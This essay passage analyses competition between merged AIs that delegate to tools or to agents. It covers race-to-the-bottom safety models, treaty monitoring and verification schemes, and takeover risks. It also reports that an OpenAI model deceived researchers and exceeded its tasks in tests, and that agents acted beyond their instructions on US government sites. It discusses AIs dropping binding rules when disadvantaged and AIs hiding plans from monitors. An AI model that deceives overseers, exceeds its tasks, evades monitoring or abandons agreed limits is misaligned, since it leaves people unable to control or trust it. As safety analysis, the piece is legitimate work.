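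If Hanson is right, the 95% growth rate already includes the ordinary losses, and the extra hazard is close to zero. That seems reasonable for an agent that can only pad its expenses. His view is less reassuring about a manager who can seize power, which is the risk that the hazard in the model represents.

### Whether agents really grow faster

The growth advantage is also in dispute. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues on economic grounds that relying on tools is a "highly unstable equilibrium", because anyone who switches to agents gains an advantage, and markets and armies penalise those who don't follow.

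One of Gwern's examples is YouTube, which once recommended videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, then switched to a system that had learned by reinforcement which recommendations worked best over time. The lead researcher called the change the site's largest single improvement in two years. Other examples concern people who supervise machines. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 their mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. The US Air Force has found it very hard to recruit enough pilots to oversee its drones.

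The chess and drone examples apply only weakly to a merged AI, because its centre can improve along with its tools. The centre would be in the grandmaster's position only if the tools became better than it at choosing between their suggestions. The YouTube example applies more strongly, because the gain came from a system that took account of the later effects of its choices. A tool with a short task has less opportunity to do this.

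Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain. The hazard in the growth model corresponds to those fears. The economic argument therefore gives good reason to expect agents to grow faster, but it doesn't show that the extra growth is worth the risk.

Drexler argues that general agents offer no compelling extra value. Military and economic competition reward results, such as a disarmed opponent or a well-designed spacecraft, and he says services that can build further services can produce any result an agent could. He adds that anyone who believes an agent could do more has either misunderstood the services model or rejected it as infeasible or incoherent.

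This reply settles by definition what services can do, but competitors care about speed and cost too. It also relies partly on agents with bounded goals, which a merged AI that uses only tools could not use.

Drexler also concedes that AI services powerful enough to do everything could be used to build a general agent, and that somebody will probably build one unless others prevent it. He hopes that by then the services will have made the world secure enough to contain it.

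Wei Dai doubted there would be time for this, because somebody could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, give the pair internet access, and have an agent almost as soon as the services existed. If whoever did this quickly might take over the world before anyone else had prepared a defence, that alone would be a strong motive to do it. Rohin Shah at first answered that a planner that thinks for an hour and an executor that takes one step at a time are both bounded, so together they would not seek power. Dai pointed out that a plan to cure cancer might still include deceiving anyone likely to interfere. Shah accepted this, but thought dangerous subgoals would be easier to deal with in a plan than in the service that wrote it.

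A merged AI can reject such plans from its own tools, but it cannot make its rivals do the same. If agents are easy to assemble from tools, a merged AI that shares or sells good tools also helps its competitors build agents.

Dai gave another reason to expect pressure towards a single agent. Such an agent would improve itself faster than a collection of services with the same resources, because the services would lose some progress to conflicts between them. Even small losses would matter. Suppose the agent doubles its abilities every ten months and the services take eleven. After ten years, the agent has doubled its abilities 12 times and the services about 10.9 times, which puts the agent ahead by a factor of 2.1.

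Shah found this reasonable but thought it missed the main argument for services, which was that they seemed easier to build. For a merged AI, the argument also depends on what "unified" means. A centre that did all its own research would be unified, but it could do only a limited amount. If it handed the research to subagents, it would avoid internal conflict only if they were faithful.

### Whether anything selects for efficiency

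Faster growth puts pressure on other countries only if growing slowly has consequences for them. Dai and Shah disagreed about whether it would. Dai thought that some countries would place their whole economy under one AGI as soon as they could, and would then outcompete countries that were unwilling to. Shah asked what the countries would be competing for, since an inefficient country does not vanish. Its voters may choose a new government, but then governments are competing to please voters, not to outgrow other countries.

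As a historical example, Dai noted that many people in the West wanted to adopt central planning when the Soviet Union's planned economy looked as if it might outperform market economies. Dai also argued that inefficient countries would eventually control so few resources that they had little say in the future of the universe. Shah replied that this would influence governments only if they thought through the long-term effects of AI, considered this argument and trusted it enough to act. Shah added that nothing resembling natural selection would otherwise push them to act, because there was no feedback along the way.

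Dai admitted oversimplifying, and said the earlier pressure would come from domestic politics and competition for power and prestige, as well as from war. Shah had already agreed that direct military competition would push countries towards centralisation.

Shah's objection is stronger for merged AIs in one respect. There might be only three or four of them, and they would not breed, so natural selection would have very little effect. But they could meet Shah's conditions much more easily than governments can. An AI with a goal spanning centuries would presumably think about the long term and act on its conclusions. It would also see that disloyal subagents are a bad bet on average. It would probably give up the rule only if it expected a larger rival to attack it or to take resources it could not get back.

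Shulman explained how a lead in growth could quickly become military power. A group of emulations whose members accepted deletion could save a worker at its most alert, make a copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards, which might multiply productivity several times. It could also try training methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best. Shulman thought that economies of emulations might double in size every few weeks. If two countries start with economies of equal size, and one doubles every four weeks and the other every five, the first is six times the size of the second after a year. The faster country might disarm the slower one, or the slower one might have to abandon any law against such workforces.

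A country whose members will sacrifice themselves could also be more willing to fight. In Shulman's example, a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Individuals who value their own lives would find this terrible, but a group that can restore its members from saved copies would lose little that it couldn't replace.

These groups are close to rivals with faithful subagents, because deleting each copy after a short time also prevents its values from drifting. But a merged AI that uses only tools already has some of the same advantages. It can copy a tool at its best and delete it after an hour, and the tool has no wish to survive. The merged AI still lacks workers that can use their own judgement.

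### More rivals, fewer precautions

In the growth model, the danger from a rival's subagents falls on that rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which a careless winner can harm everyone. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The AI succeeds with probability s, using the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with a payoff of 0. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures the enmity between teams.

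Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The team was going to win anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The two are equal when s = µ/(en), which makes the risk of disaster

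1 − µ/(en),

or zero if µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity is only 0.5, it is zero for two teams and 60% for five.

A merged AI that appoints subagents to keep ahead of its rivals similarly trades safety for speed. The model therefore suggests that tool-only delegation will be harder to maintain when there are many rivals, and when the AIs' goals conflict badly.

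When each team knows its own capability but not the others', adding teams can either lower or raise the risk. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. When capability matters less, extra teams again increase the risk.

The risk can also rise when teams know more about each other. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, it goes from 50% to 67% if each team can see the other's capability, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. AIs that merge also reduce the enmity between them, since their successor pursues all their goals.

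### AI companies in 2026

By late 2026, AI companies were selling agents to both consumers and programmers, as we would expect if Gwern's argument is right. OpenAI launched three models in September and planned another, GPT-6.1 Astra, for October. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), Astra would have carried out more complex tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's programming agent.

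OpenAI then decided not to release it, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that in tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

OpenAI had also interrupted its training. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. In September it stopped training its latest models after some of its agents, while searching US government websites, did things nobody had asked them to do. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange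 Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that OpenAI expected to have to pause again.

Competition evidently did not force OpenAI to release every model it had or to train without interruption. But the company was delaying agents rather than replacing them with tools. The Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) notes that the September pause affected only internal work, while ChatGPT and the public API kept running. OpenAI also planned to replace an abandoned training run with one that had more safeguards. Its rival Anthropic had argued in August that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observes that neither company was stopping.

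A pause also sets a competitor back much less than a permanent rule does. In the growth model, a tool user that stops for a month ends up about 7% smaller than it would have been, and the percentage does not increase afterwards. A rule that takes 5 points off its growth rate produces the same shortfall after 18 months, and the shortfall keeps growing. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a competitor will accept an occasional delay, but weak evidence that it would accept a lasting disadvantage.

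Governments could reduce the disadvantage by restricting everyone. OpenAI has asked for mandatory national safety requirements and compatible international standards, and the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown. A company willing to be careful only if others were too would ask for much the same thing, though a company might also favour rules for other reasons, such as its reputation. President Trump rejected the idea of "putting on brakes" and, Condon reports, said that the United States was leading China and would keep its lead. Dai expected this kind of competition between states, although here one government wants to preserve a lead it thinks it already has.

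### Binding the merged AI

The merging AIs might include a rule in their founding agreement that their successor may delegate only to tools. But a successor that maximises the agreed weighted sum of their utilities does not value this restriction in itself. It will follow the rule while doing so serves those goals, and drop it if the rule puts it at too great a disadvantage against a rival.

The founders could make the rule part of the goal by subtracting a penalty for every subagent. Suppose the penalty is 10. The merged AI would then not appoint a subagent that adds 5 units of value, but it would still appoint one that adds 1,000 in a war. A penalty large enough to rule out that one might cause the merged AI to lose the war, which neither founder would want. The penalty would also encourage the merged AI to build systems that fall just outside the definition of a subagent, since every definition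 has borderline cases.

A conditional rule would suit the founders better. The merged AI could agree to use only tools as long as its rivals did the same. OpenAI's safety framework has included a similar clause, which allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Such a rule works only if the merged AI discovers breaches quickly. In the growth model, a rival that secretly switches to subagents is about 0.4% larger after a month than a tool user that started at the same size, and 28% larger after five years. Monthly inspections would therefore leave little to gain from cheating, unless growth were as fast as in Shulman's economies.

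Dai thought it much easier to check an AI during construction than to prove what an existing AI is running. Rivals could attend the merger, watch the founders build the new AI at a site that everyone can monitor, and check that its centre is the only part with goals. They would have to inspect it again whenever it changed. Since nobody has a reliable test for goals, they would probably do better to inspect what each system is allowed to do, how the centre trained it and when its permissions end. They could not count on any part of the AI to reveal its plans. Bostrom noted that perfectly loyal parts would help an AI to pursue secret plans over a long period, and tools would be no more likely to expose them.

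Shulman suggested a way for groups of emulations that distrust one another to enforce a treaty. Each group would contribute copies of its members to joint monitoring teams, which would work inside software that all sides could examine. Any member could raise the alarm independently. Messages would be short and public to prevent hidden codes, and the monitors would regularly return to an earlier saved state. They could then search a country thoroughly without passing its secrets to their own side.

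Shulman's monitors are agents with loyalties, so merged AIs that wanted to keep the rule would have to send tools instead. Each could write a program that searched the other's systems for unapproved permissions and returned only a yes or a no. Such a limited report would also avoid the danger in the race model, where teams take more risks once they know how capable their rivals are. Inspections would miss any site the inspectors didn't know about, and distant sites would be the easiest to hide.

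Rivals that cannot verify one another could still merge. Dai thought that any society of AIs might end up as a single AI for this reason, and that AI could then use tools without a rival overtaking it. The terms of a merger would depend on when the rivals agreed. A tool user that merges with an equally large rival can ask for half the weight in the new goal. If it waits ten years and the rival's subagents turn out to be faithful, it will bring only 27% of the combined resources and can expect a correspondingly smaller weight.
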